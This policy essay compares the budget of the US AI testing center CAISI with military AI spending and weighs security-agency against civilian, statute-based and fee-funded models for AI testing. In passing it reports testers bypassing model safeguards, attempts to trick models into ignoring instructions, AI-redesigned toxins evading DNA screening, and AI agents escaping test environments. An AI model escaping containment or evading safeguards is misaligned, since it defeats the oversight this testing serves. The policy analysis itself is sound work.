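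Even a ratio adjusted for timing would compare two different activities. DAWG would buy drones, interceptors and containers, and their cost rises with the number bought. CAISI produces information about models, and the cost of an assessment, such as its one of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, doesn't depend on how many agencies read it. A government that bought ten times as many identical drones would need to spend ten times as much on them, but it could test their software once.

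The Pentagon plans to buy successive versions of drones rather than one kind in bulk. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, said the money would pay for "incremental capability", with new versions arriving in weeks. Each new version may need its own tests, and so may each new use of the same software, so the need for testing rises with the number of different AI systems and uses. The Pentagon is adding both quickly. Its 1.2 million GenAI.mil users had already deployed more than 60,000 AI agents by May, according to Stanley.

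The administration wants to spend 1,950 times as much on acquiring military AI as on CAISI, its civilian testing center, but this ratio is weak evidence that CAISI has too little money. Whether the government tests AI adequately depends partly on how much testing the Pentagon and other departments do themselves.

### What these departments spend on testing AI

The fairest comparison would be between CAISI's budget and what defense, intelligence and energy departments spend on testing how AI systems perform and fail. Public documents show that such testing exists but rarely give its cost.

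In its overview book, the Pentagon promises resources to "objectively evaluate the performance" of its AI tools in real time and to test new autonomous systems so that it can deliver them sooner. It says it aims to drop models that perform badly and share the ones that work, but it gives no budget figure. Stanley's testimony doesn't include a testing budget either, although he listed the ability to test systems in live environments among the things the Pentagon can offer AI companies.

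Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, is the most likely to do this work. *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* (Martin, 2025) reports that the office received $139.9 million in FY2025 and lists AI testing and evaluation among its activities. ExecutiveGov names some of the tools. COBRRA monitors models in use and detects when their input data no longer resembles their training data, which can make their predictions wrong. JATIC is a set of tools for testing AI before the military relies on it.

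If testing took a tenth of the office's $139.9 million, a share chosen only for illustration, it would cost about $14 million, more than CAISI's whole budget. The office's budget is also hard to follow from year to year. Defense One reported a request of $45 million for FY2026, while a separate Pentagon program for shared AI tools, Alpha-1, was growing rapidly.

HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* lists $53.3 million for Alpha-1 in FY2025 and a Pentagon request of $582.6 million for FY2026. The program pays for labeled data, access to commercial AI models, cloud computing, simulation, and testing and evaluation tools. HigherGov doesn't list a separate amount for the testing tools. CAISI's $10 million is less than 2 percent of the Alpha-1 request, so even a small part of the program could exceed the civilian center's entire funding.

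The Pentagon has a separate testing account, "Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense", which pays for independent checks on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The account covers every kind of weapon, and the public table doesn't show how much goes to AI.

| | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense | $348.7 million | $336.1 million | $112.4 million |
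| All Pentagon research, development and testing | $143.3 billion | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion |

The FY2027 request would cut the account by two-thirds, or $224 million, while raising the Pentagon's overall budget for research, development and testing by 63 percent. The account's share of that budget would fall from about 0.16 percent in FY2026 to about 0.03 percent. The cut is about eight times the $28 million that the administration requested for CAISI.

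The one account set aside for independent testing would shrink as the number of autonomous weapons grows. Total weapons testing may not fall, though, because the military services also run tests with their own money and the Pentagon may have moved some of the work to other accounts.

DAWG also works with American commandos to test and evaluate systems, according to Bloomberg Government. The tests help the Pentagon decide which drones to buy, and the companies get the results so they can improve their products. If DAWG spent 1 percent of its FY2026 budget on these tests, that would be $2.3 million, nearly a quarter of CAISI's budget.

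The Pentagon tests whether a model identifies the right vehicle, or whether a drone still works when an enemy jams its signals. CAISI evaluates what a model can do for any user, including a hacker or a chemical weapons maker. Some military tests, such as attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, would be useful to both agencies, but others would be of little use to a civilian one.

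The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, opened an AI Security Center in 2023. The center's work is closer to CAISI's than most military testing is, because it studies how foreign governments and hackers could attack or steal AI systems. The NSA is funded through classified intelligence and defense accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the center's budget is larger than CAISI's.

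The Energy Department's laboratories have knowledge that a civilian testing center can't easily buy. Physicists at the weapons laboratories can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct and whether it would help someone build one. The department could pay for that work from its weapons, computing or science budgets. The spending categories that the White House announced for its $5 billion science program don't include testing AI models.

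CAISI's joint projects with these departments make the budgets even harder to separate. When a laboratory physicist spends a month writing questions for CAISI, the Energy Department may pay the salary. In that case, CAISI's $10 million would understate the cost of its tests, because part of that cost would be in the laboratory's budget.

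## The case for funding AI testing as national security

People who want governments to fund AI testing as national security tend to expect that lawmakers who disagree about most AI policy will pay for protection from hackers, weapons and foreign rivals, though they rarely say so outright. Security arguments for testing come from British ministers, officials in the Biden and Trump administrations, members of Congress from both parties, OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

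Supporters of this funding disagree about who should do the testing. Some would pay a civilian body such as CAISI to do security work, while others would move the testing into the NSA or the Energy Department's laboratories.

### Support from both parties

The Biden administration was already making the security case in November 2024, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called safe AI "a public safety and national security imperative", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, chaired the taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which brought in experts from the Pentagon, the NSA, ten Energy Department laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

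The TRAINS taskforce outlasted the administration that created it. President Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order in January 2025, and five months later his commerce secretary dropped "safety" from the institute's name. The renamed institute, CAISI, kept the taskforce going, and by May 2026 it included more than ten agencies. Supporters of security funding can cite this as a sign that a new government may drop a safety mission but keep the security work. This is only one case, though, and the taskforce costs little to keep because it draws on its members' existing staff.

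Members of Congress from both parties have backed CAISI, and Republicans have often praised its work on Chinese models. In a June 2026 letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center continue its work alongside the NSA (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He valued its public comparisons of Chinese and American models and its findings about security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which help businesses avoid unsafe products. Representative Obernolte also commended CAISI's report on DeepSeek at a House hearing on the administration's AI plans (Tech Policy Press transcript). He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, later drafted the Great American AI Act, which would give CAISI a basis in law.

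CNAS asked Congress in September 2025 to authorize CAISI and give it "stable, long-term funding", as part of a plan to defend against AI-assisted hacking (Beard (2025), in *National security think tank advocates for legislation to support research*).

Arguments other than security also appeal to both parties. When Lutnick renamed the institute, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said its survival reflected bipartisan support for both American leadership in AI and monitoring the risks (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to House appropriators asking for more money on grounds of competitiveness and public trust, without mentioning national security.

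### Why Britain dropped "safety"

In Britain, Labour inherited the AI Safety Institute from the Conservatives and gave it a new name and a security mission seven months after taking office. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Those subjects were the most likely to make testing look like political control of what AI models say.

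Kyle presented the new name as a change of emphasis. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they are right, the new name made the institute's work easier to defend while changing little of it.

Kyle also announced new partners for the institute in the speech. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on AI's potential uses in weapons science. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Each partnership gives another department a reason to want the institute to continue.

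### The worst risks are already security risks

Supporters also argue that the national security label is accurate. The dangers that most worry AI researchers include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which governments already treat as security matters.

Kyle told the Munich conference that in 2024 AI models had performed at PhD level on chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that testers could get around the safeguards of every model the institute had examined. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), cites a test of practical virology lab problems on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo beat 43 percent of the expert virologists who took it. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins such as ricin so that they got past the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders.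 AI models have improved considerably since then.

Egan and colleagues' most useful argument is that testing the best American models can give officials time to repair software or prepare vaccines and treatments before hostile hackers have the same capabilities. Once a leading model has a capability, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models soon acquire it too. CAISI's finding that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed American models by four to six months suggests that this time can be short.

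Egan and colleagues also argue that companies have weak incentives to do this work themselves. Safeguards cost money and can delay a launch, while the damage from a biological attack would fall on everyone. Lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to help the government assess weapons risks because helping might expose the company to liability or regulation.

These arguments give governments a good reason to test AI and to treat some of the results as security information, but they don't show which agency should do the testing.

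### What security agencies know

The case for involving security agencies rests mainly on their knowledge and facilities. AI companies lack the classified information needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, for example. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

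Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July 2025 that the government is "very well equipped" to supply such experts, according to Egan and colleagues. He suggested running tests in places like the Energy Department. The NSA has one of the government's deepest groups of technical cyber experts, and its AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Because the NSA follows foreign hackers every day, it can also tell testers which attacks those hackers are attempting, so that the tests resemble real threats.

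Secure computing is harder to borrow. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its developer's controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes keeping such models on a government computer cluster with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to resist a foreign state's hackers. The cluster could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its largest models in 2024. The main difficulty is the security, which takes a long time to build.

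Britain's AISI shows that a civilian body can draw on this knowledge without belonging to a security agency. It builds on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

Moving AI testing into a security agency would not guarantee that the testing program had the right people, because security agencies can lose their experts too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Trump administration closed a National Security Council unit for health security and broke up the parts of the intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security that handled biological threats. Horizon reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government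 networks, lost about a third of its staff in a year.

### Paying a civilian body for security work

Most published proposals would keep AI testing in the Commerce Department and give CAISI more security work and more money. They vary widely in cost.

| Proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| House bill to write CAISI into law, as of June 2026 | $20 million authorized |
| President's FY2027 request | $28 million for the year |
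| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million a year |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million authorized |
| Federation of American Scientists' "CAISI+" | $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |

The two bills would only authorize the money. According to Transformer, lawmakers wanted the House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to authorize closer to $100 million, but a rule barred them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. Transformer also puts CAISI's current funding at about $15 million a year, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years.

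Egan and colleagues want CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks and share its technical knowledge with other agencies, which would keep their own specialists. The $59.2 million they propose is nearly six times what Congress now allows the center, but equals about 0.05 percent of American private investment in AI in 2024.

CAISI+ would be more like a security agency. Its 80 to 150 technical staff would test models for dangerous abilities and study how to keep AI under control, and the center would have its own secure computing. By law, its director would be the main adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials.

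The memo suggests a five-year authorization. At full budget from the first year, CAISI+ would cost about $490 million to $1.05 billion over the five years, including setup. The top of that range is close to DAWG's request for ordinary annual funding for FY2027 alone.

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a separate proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would have the Commerce Department sponsor a new federally funded research center, an outside organization that works for the government under a long-term agreement. The laboratory would work on AI security risks as well as standards and exports.

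OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) also calls for CAISI to become the government's main institution for the safety of the most advanced AI, backed by a security plan involving many agencies. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend changes, but it couldn't block a release.

The company has its own interests in the blueprint, which would stop states from regulating the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that the blueprint describes this restriction much more fully than the testing methods, the danger thresholds or the bodies that would assess models.

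The main risk for a civilian body is that more powerful offices will ignore it. When the administration restricted the export of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, Chris Fall, who then led CAISI, reportedly received a briefing on their technical abilities. His office also seems to have tested the models days earlier, but its evaluations had little apparent effect on the decision, according to Transformer. No agency or company is legally required to act on CAISI's findings. The June 2026 executive order on AI security had already assigned a classified test of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and gave NIST only a consulting role.

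### Moving testing into security agencies

A security agency would already have the classified information and secure buildings that a civilian tester has to borrow. Kratsios suggested in 2025 that the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could assess whether AI helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Horizon considers the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, possible sites for classified testing because they have suitable facilities and expertise in all three types of weapons.

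Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. They worry that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with finding fault in American companies' products. Transformer doesn't expect a move soon.

Nobody appears to have published a price for such a move. According to the CAISI+ memo, the main supercomputing center at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory costs about $200 million to $300 million a year to run, and a new facility of that kind costs $400 million to $600 million to build. A move would need only a small part of that capacity, so it might cost less than building secure computing for CAISI. The spending would also be harder to see inside a laboratory's much larger budget.

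The risks are clearest at the NSA. Under the executive order, the agency's director helps set the classified standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no technically qualified outsider would be in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the work. These centers have security-cleared staff and secure buildings, and limits on outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. The checks would add time and cost, and agencies would still make the final decision.

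AI companies might also cooperate less. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the order could cause confusion about how closely the NSA would examine companies' models, and wanted CAISI to do the evaluations instead (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, fears that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). He thinks mostly unclassified tests by a civilian agency would prevent that. Ball and OpenAI both want fewer barriers to releasing models, so people who favor licensing may see the outcome Ball fears as an advantage.

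Moving the work could also split it among agencies. The NSA knows about hacking and the weapons laboratories know about nuclear devices, but neither could easily judge every danger in a model that can help with both. Egan and colleagues note that before 1958 several American agencies and the military shared responsibility for aviation safety, which led to conflict and weak enforcement until Congress created a single civilian agency.

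### Would being close to the White House help?

ABC News reported in November 2026 that some people argue CAISI's new tie to the White House could bring it prominence and perhaps money. That is plausible, because the White House budget office reviews NIST's request, and CAISI would have allies in that review if the president's advisers used its work.

The claim is still a prediction. The president's request to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million came months before the new arrangement, so the arrangement can't explain it. Congress also has to approve the increase, and members who distrust the president may be less willing to fund a testing center that seems to work for him.

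Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AISI, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. According to Transformer, AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does. But AISI has a larger budget than CAISI and more than three times its staff, so its influence may not come from Leung's role as adviser.

### Harms that have no security angle

Critics object that security testing leaves out many of the people AI harms. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants doesn't threaten national security, however many people it affects. When Britain launched its institute in 2023, the government said the institute would explore all the risks, including social harms, and eWeek called the 2025 change a significant departure from that mandate. Carvao (2025) similarly criticized the renaming of the American institute as a turn from public accountability and long-term risks toward speed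 and competition.

Kyle (2025) answered the objection in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He said other DSIT programs dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. He also defined security broadly enough to include fraud, child sexual abuse and the danger of people losing control of advanced AI.

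This division of labor is reasonable if the other programs have staff and money. In the United States, the rest of NIST's AI program received about $45 million in FY2026, several times CAISI's share, and its voluntary guide to managing AI risks covers much more than security. But this arrangement doesn't oblige a government to fund work on bias, and a minister who has moved that work out of the testing body can later cancel the program that took it over.

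The boundary also depends on who is in office. Kyle told AISI to stay out of questions about free speech, while the Trump administration, in its AI plan, told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party ideology.

### Would a small unit be absorbed?

Others fear that if a testing center as small as CAISI depends on security agencies for money, experts and data, those agencies will take over its work. The NSA could easily afford to hire away the center's best testers. Horizon reported in June 2026 that some evaluation work might already be shifting from CAISI to the NSA, although the Commerce Department became more central again within weeks.

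Egan and colleagues reply that civilian institutes and security agencies need each other. CAISI has working relationships with AI companies and knows how to test general-purpose models, while the security agencies know about particular threats. TRAINS worked this way, and the civilian institute chaired it. AISI also works with the defense ministry's laboratory and the Home Office while remaining part of DSIT.

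AISI has about £60 million a year and TRAINS has a clearly defined chair, so neither shows that a poorly funded center could be effective. Egan and colleagues therefore want the government to increase CAISI's budget and name it the lead agency on AI risks. The House bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would also order a study of whether to move the center from NIST to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department.

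## The case for a civilian body with its own law and income

In 2025 Lutnick renamed the American institute and rewrote its tasks with a press statement, and a later commerce secretary could close it the same way. AISI has no founding law either. Supporters of a civilian body want a statute that makes it hard to abolish, outsiders who will defend it, and income that doesn't depend on what the current government fears. They also argue that people won't trust tests whose results they can't see.

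Groups with different politics support a civilian center with a basis in law, including the Federation of American Scientists, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the conservative America First Policy Institute. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute complains that CAISI is neither authorized by statute nor properly funded. It also worries that a future administration could impose diversity programs on such an office. Some of these groups would also give the center security work, and their main disagreement with people who want to move testing into the NSA or the weapons laboratories is over who should control the money and the results.

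In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, has argued that AISI needs legal powers to access models. It also objected in February 2025 when AISI was renamed and its new remit left out bias. Kyle said in November 2024 that an AI bill would turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but don't run day to day. Ministers postponed the bill in 2025, and AISI is still part of DSIT.

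### What H.R. 9363 would establish

The main American attempt is H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*. Obernolte introduced it on June 18, 2026, with one Democrat, Valerie Foushee, and three Republicans. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

The committee worked from a replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST and three months to appoint a director. A line at the end still uses the name "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", apparently a drafting slip.

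The center would test American models and foreign adversaries' models, compare their abilities, look for security flaws and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. Companies could sign agreements for classified or unclassified tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They could also decline, because the director would have no power to make rules or enforce them.

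The center would stay in the Commerce Department, but security agencies would have a formal role. The director would have to consult the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and members of the intelligence community. The Director of National Intelligence would also help define a "covered" AI system, and that definition determines much of what the center tests. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released earlier in June, included the intelligence agencies only "as appropriate" in developing guidelines.

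The consultation would also give the center some influence in return. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, rights that CAISI does not have today.

### How much protection the bill offers

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. The annual amount is twice the center's FY2026 ceiling but $8 million less than the president requested for FY2027. It would support roughly 30 to 40 people at the cost per person in NIST's request.

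The section creating the center would expire five years after enactment, partway through the last fiscal year it funds. The center would be harder for a commerce secretary to close than it is now, but it would need a new act of Congress to last through the early 2030s.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, Roll Call reported. He said nobody could yet know the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount but didn't want the sum to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 on technical experts whom the center could pay up to the vice president's salary. Hiring 15 people on those terms would help with the pay problem but wouldn't solve it for a center of 30 or 40 people.

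The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists three additions that the committee accepted by voice vote. They cover standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and assessments of AI that does AI research on its own.

A modest reporting requirement could matter more to the budget than any of these. Each year, within 90 days of the president's budget request, the commerce secretary would have to send Congress the center's budget, its goals and an assessment of its staffing gaps. Publishing a single budget figure would make it harder to cut the center's funding unnoticed.

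### The Senate bill and a thin constituency

The full House had not voted on H.R. 9363 by August 2026, when the bill tracker Modern Action still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

The Senate counterpart is S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced on February 26. The bill, which went to the Commerce Committee, would write CAISI into NIST's founding statute. The section creating the center has no expiry date, which makes it more durable than the House version, but it specifies no funding amount and would give the director no new enforcement power.

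In September 2024, the House Science Committee passed *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Scale AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed. An earlier version of the Senate bill also cleared its committee by voice vote that year, according to MeriTalk. Neither became law. The endorsements suggest that the bills failed more from low priority than from opposition. Many organizations liked the idea, but none seems to have needed the center enough to make Congress act.

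The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, the NIST program that the House protected from closure, is in a stronger position than CAISI because it has centers in every state, whose customers can call their representatives. CAISI's direct users are a few companies and federal agencies. Before the FY2026 spending act passed, Americans for Responsible Innovation led two dozen organizations in asking for more money for NIST, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. The act kept CAISI's ceiling at $10 million, the same as in FY2024.

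Industry groups are a second possible source of support. The Software & Information Industry Association said that NIST lacked resources and backed the Senate bill in a statement released by the Office of Sen. Todd Young (*Future of AI Innovation*, 2026). AI companies can use CAISI's tests to reassure customers, and a federal center gives them one set of methods. But their support may depend on the center having no power over them.

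On November 19, 2026, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is a more promising sign. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus's founders cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. The caucus wants lawmakers to hear from developers and independent experts and to push bipartisan bills. However, it includes only about 6 percent of the House, and its members organized around security incidents, which counts somewhat against the claim that a civilian mission can attract a constituency without the security argument.

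### Open results and a broad remit

Opponents of secret testing come from the libertarian right as well as from safety groups. In August, the Cato Institute (2026) criticized the White House's framework for testing advanced models because it doesn't reveal the companies involved, the criteria or the "trusted partners" who get early access. Independent scholars therefore can't check whether the tests were any good. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish the qualifications for trusted partners, so that a company could see why officials had accepted or rejected it.

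There is also a commercial argument for openness. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that untrustworthy products drive away customers, so pre-release testing helps American companies sell. But a classified report would do little to reassure a hospital choosing an AI system.

H.R. 9363 would not guarantee this openness. The director "may" publish evaluations but would never have to, so the bill would not have prevented CAISI's recent halt in publishing. The center could not publish a company's information without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity. The bill is unclear on whether test results count as the company's information when the company supplied the model. If they do, companies could veto the publication of results they dislike.

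Some secrecy is reasonable. A report showing exactly how a model helped a tester design a toxin would help people who want to make one, and companies would share less if rivals could read their trade secrets. A law could still require the center to publish its methods, the names of the models it tested and a summary of the results, with dangerous details in a classified annex.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, comes closer to this approach, though for private inspectors. It would require the largest developers to publish their inspectors' reports within 30 days, redact them only for listed reasons, and explain what they removed. The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

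A broad remit is supposed to help the budget by giving more people a reason to defend it. The Senate bill takes this approach, with 17 functions that include detecting AI-generated images, combating fraud, improving data for biology and chemistry, and listing occupations that need AI training. The House bill focuses more on security, and Foushee withdrew an amendment that would have added assessments of AI's risks to children.

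However, if CAISI spread its present $10 million evenly over 17 functions, each would get less than $600,000, about what one person would cost in the first year of NIST's planned expansion. A center funded this way might satisfy nobody. A broad remit could strengthen the budget only once the budget had grown enough to pay for the work.

### Regulators that live on fees

Annual appropriations leave a testing body exposed to stopgap funding bills and shifts in congressional support. Other regulators avoid some of that risk by charging the companies they oversee. Three of them illustrate the benefits and limits of fees.

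The US Food and Drug Administration began charging drug companies under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies had complained of waiting years for decisions because the agency had too few reviewers. In fiscal year 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data, plus annual fees for drugs already on sale.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has recovered most of its budget from the industry since a 1990 law required it to. In FY2024 it charged companies a little over $300 an hour to review their applications. It also charges each operating reactor an annual fee of about $5 million. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees banks, brokers and insurers, charges the firms it authorizes an annual levy.

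| Regulator | Share of income from fees | How stable the money has been |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | About 47 percent in FY2023, or $3.1 billion of $6.7 billion | Drug fees rose from about $36 million in 1993 to more than $1 billion a year |
| NRC | About 85 percent in FY2024, or roughly $800 million of $944 million | Total budget fell from about $1.07 billion in 2010 to $844 million in 2021, then recovered somewhat |
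| FCA | Effectively all, about £755 million in 2024-25 | Up from about £432 million in 2013-14 |

The FDA's fees have grown fast partly because drug companies got faster reviews in return. Every five years the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, and Congress then renews the fee law, as it has six times so far. The agency usually aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of urgent ones within six, plus up to two months to accept the file for most new drugs. Approval times roughly halved in the program's first decade. Companies lobby for renewal because a lapse would delay their own products. The current law expires in September 2027.

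Those deadlines may make drug approvals less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed the data. Either way, companies had gained influence over how quickly the agency works, though not over its decisions.

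Congress must also approve the collection of FDA fees in each year's appropriations, and the agency can't charge them unless its ordinary funding stays above a set floor. The floor stops Congress from replacing public money with company fees. During the shutdowns of 2018-19 and 2025, the FDA could still review applications that companies had already paid for, but it couldn't accept new ones that required a fee.

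The NRC's history is less encouraging. Companies planned many new reactors in the late 2000s but built few, several old plants closed, and the agency shrank as its workload fell. That left fewer reactors to cover its fixed costs. Congress responded with a 2019 law that limits the annual fee for each reactor, and in 2024 it cut the hourly rate the NRC charges companies designing advanced reactors by more than half. The industry had lobbied for both. Congress still decides the NRC's total spending each year, so the fees mainly spare taxpayers the cost. The fees also gave the commission little protection from the president, who fired one of its commissioners in June 2025.

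The FCA has the most independent income because its board sets the budget after consulting the industry, and Parliament doesn't vote on it. Firms that refuse to pay lose permission to operate, but the industry advises the regulator through a statutory panel and has influence through ministers. A 2023 act gave the FCA a secondary duty to support the industry's growth and competitiveness. In March 2025, after objections from firms and the government, the FCA dropped a plan to name more of the companies it was investigating.

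Fees have therefore provided larger and often steadier budgets, which supports the civilian view. But they haven't removed political control, and they have shifted some influence to the companies that pay them. All three regulators can also keep a company from doing business by withholding approval, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do.

### What a fee on AI developers would need

A compulsory testing fee requires a law that makes testing mandatory. As long as testing is voluntary, a company that objects to the fee can withdraw, and the tester loses both its access and its income. NIST already charges customers to calibrate their instruments, but those customers want the service and can go without it. H.R. 9363 leaves testing voluntary, so a large fee under it would give developers a reason to stop participating.

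Congress would also have to let the center keep and spend what it collected, since money paid to a federal agency otherwise goes to the Treasury. If lawmakers had to approve the amount each year, as they do for the NRC, a stopgap funding bill could freeze the center's budget even while companies kept paying it.

New York has partly adopted this model. Its RAISE Act requires large AI developers to file disclosure statements every two years and to pay pro rata assessments for the state office that oversees them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's similar law has no such charge. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and puts the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI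 Developers* (2026). The assessments fund enforcement and the handling of paperwork and incident reports, not a laboratory that tests models. A federal law that overrides state AI rules, as Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would in many cases, could end the arrangement before its results are known.

The federal FRONTIER Act would charge large developers an annual registration fee. The bill limits the fee to the cost of running the register, so it would not pay for CAISI's tests. A developer that failed to register or pay would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The earlier draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, as well as fees for licensing private inspectors, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

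Lawmakers would then need a basis for the charge. Suppose Congress required testing for every company that develops the most advanced models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue, the June draft's threshold for a "large" developer. Suppose also that five companies qualified and the center had to raise $28 million, the president's request for FY2027. The revenues below are invented.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Bill if all pay equally | Bill in proportion to revenue |
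|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $5.6 million | $14.0 million |
| B | $30 billion | $5.6 million | $8.4 million |
| C | $15 billion | $5.6 million | $4.2 million |
| D | $4 billion | $5.6 million | $1.1 million |
| E | $1 billion | $5.6 million | $0.3 million |

If the five companies paid equal bills, company E would pay 0.56 percent of its revenue and company A about 0.01 percent. Bills in proportion to revenue would cost each company a trivial 0.028 percent, but A would supply half of the center's income. If A stopped building advanced models, the other four would have to pay twice as much or the center would lose $14 million. A cash reserve would give the center time to adjust, and a limit on any one company's share would reduce A's influence.

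A charge per test would match the center's work more closely, but it would give companies a reason to release fewer models or describe a new model as a minor update. The center's income would also vary with release schedules. A charge based on revenue is simpler. Britain chose a similar system for Ofcom, the communications regulator, in which large online services pay for its online safety work according to their worldwide revenue.

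None of these formulas would apply to Z.ai or other Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. CAISI spends part of its effort testing such models, and American developers could fairly object to paying for tests of their competitors. Congress would probably have to fund that work, much as it pays for the NRC's international activities. A fee could therefore only supplement the annual appropriation.

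The FDA's example suggests that developers would want faster reviews in return for paying fees. The June 2026 executive order on AI security already envisages access for up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners. A fee law might turn such a period into a deadline for the tester, which a well-staffed center could manage but which would be risky for one with 15 or 20 people.

### Company and philanthropic money

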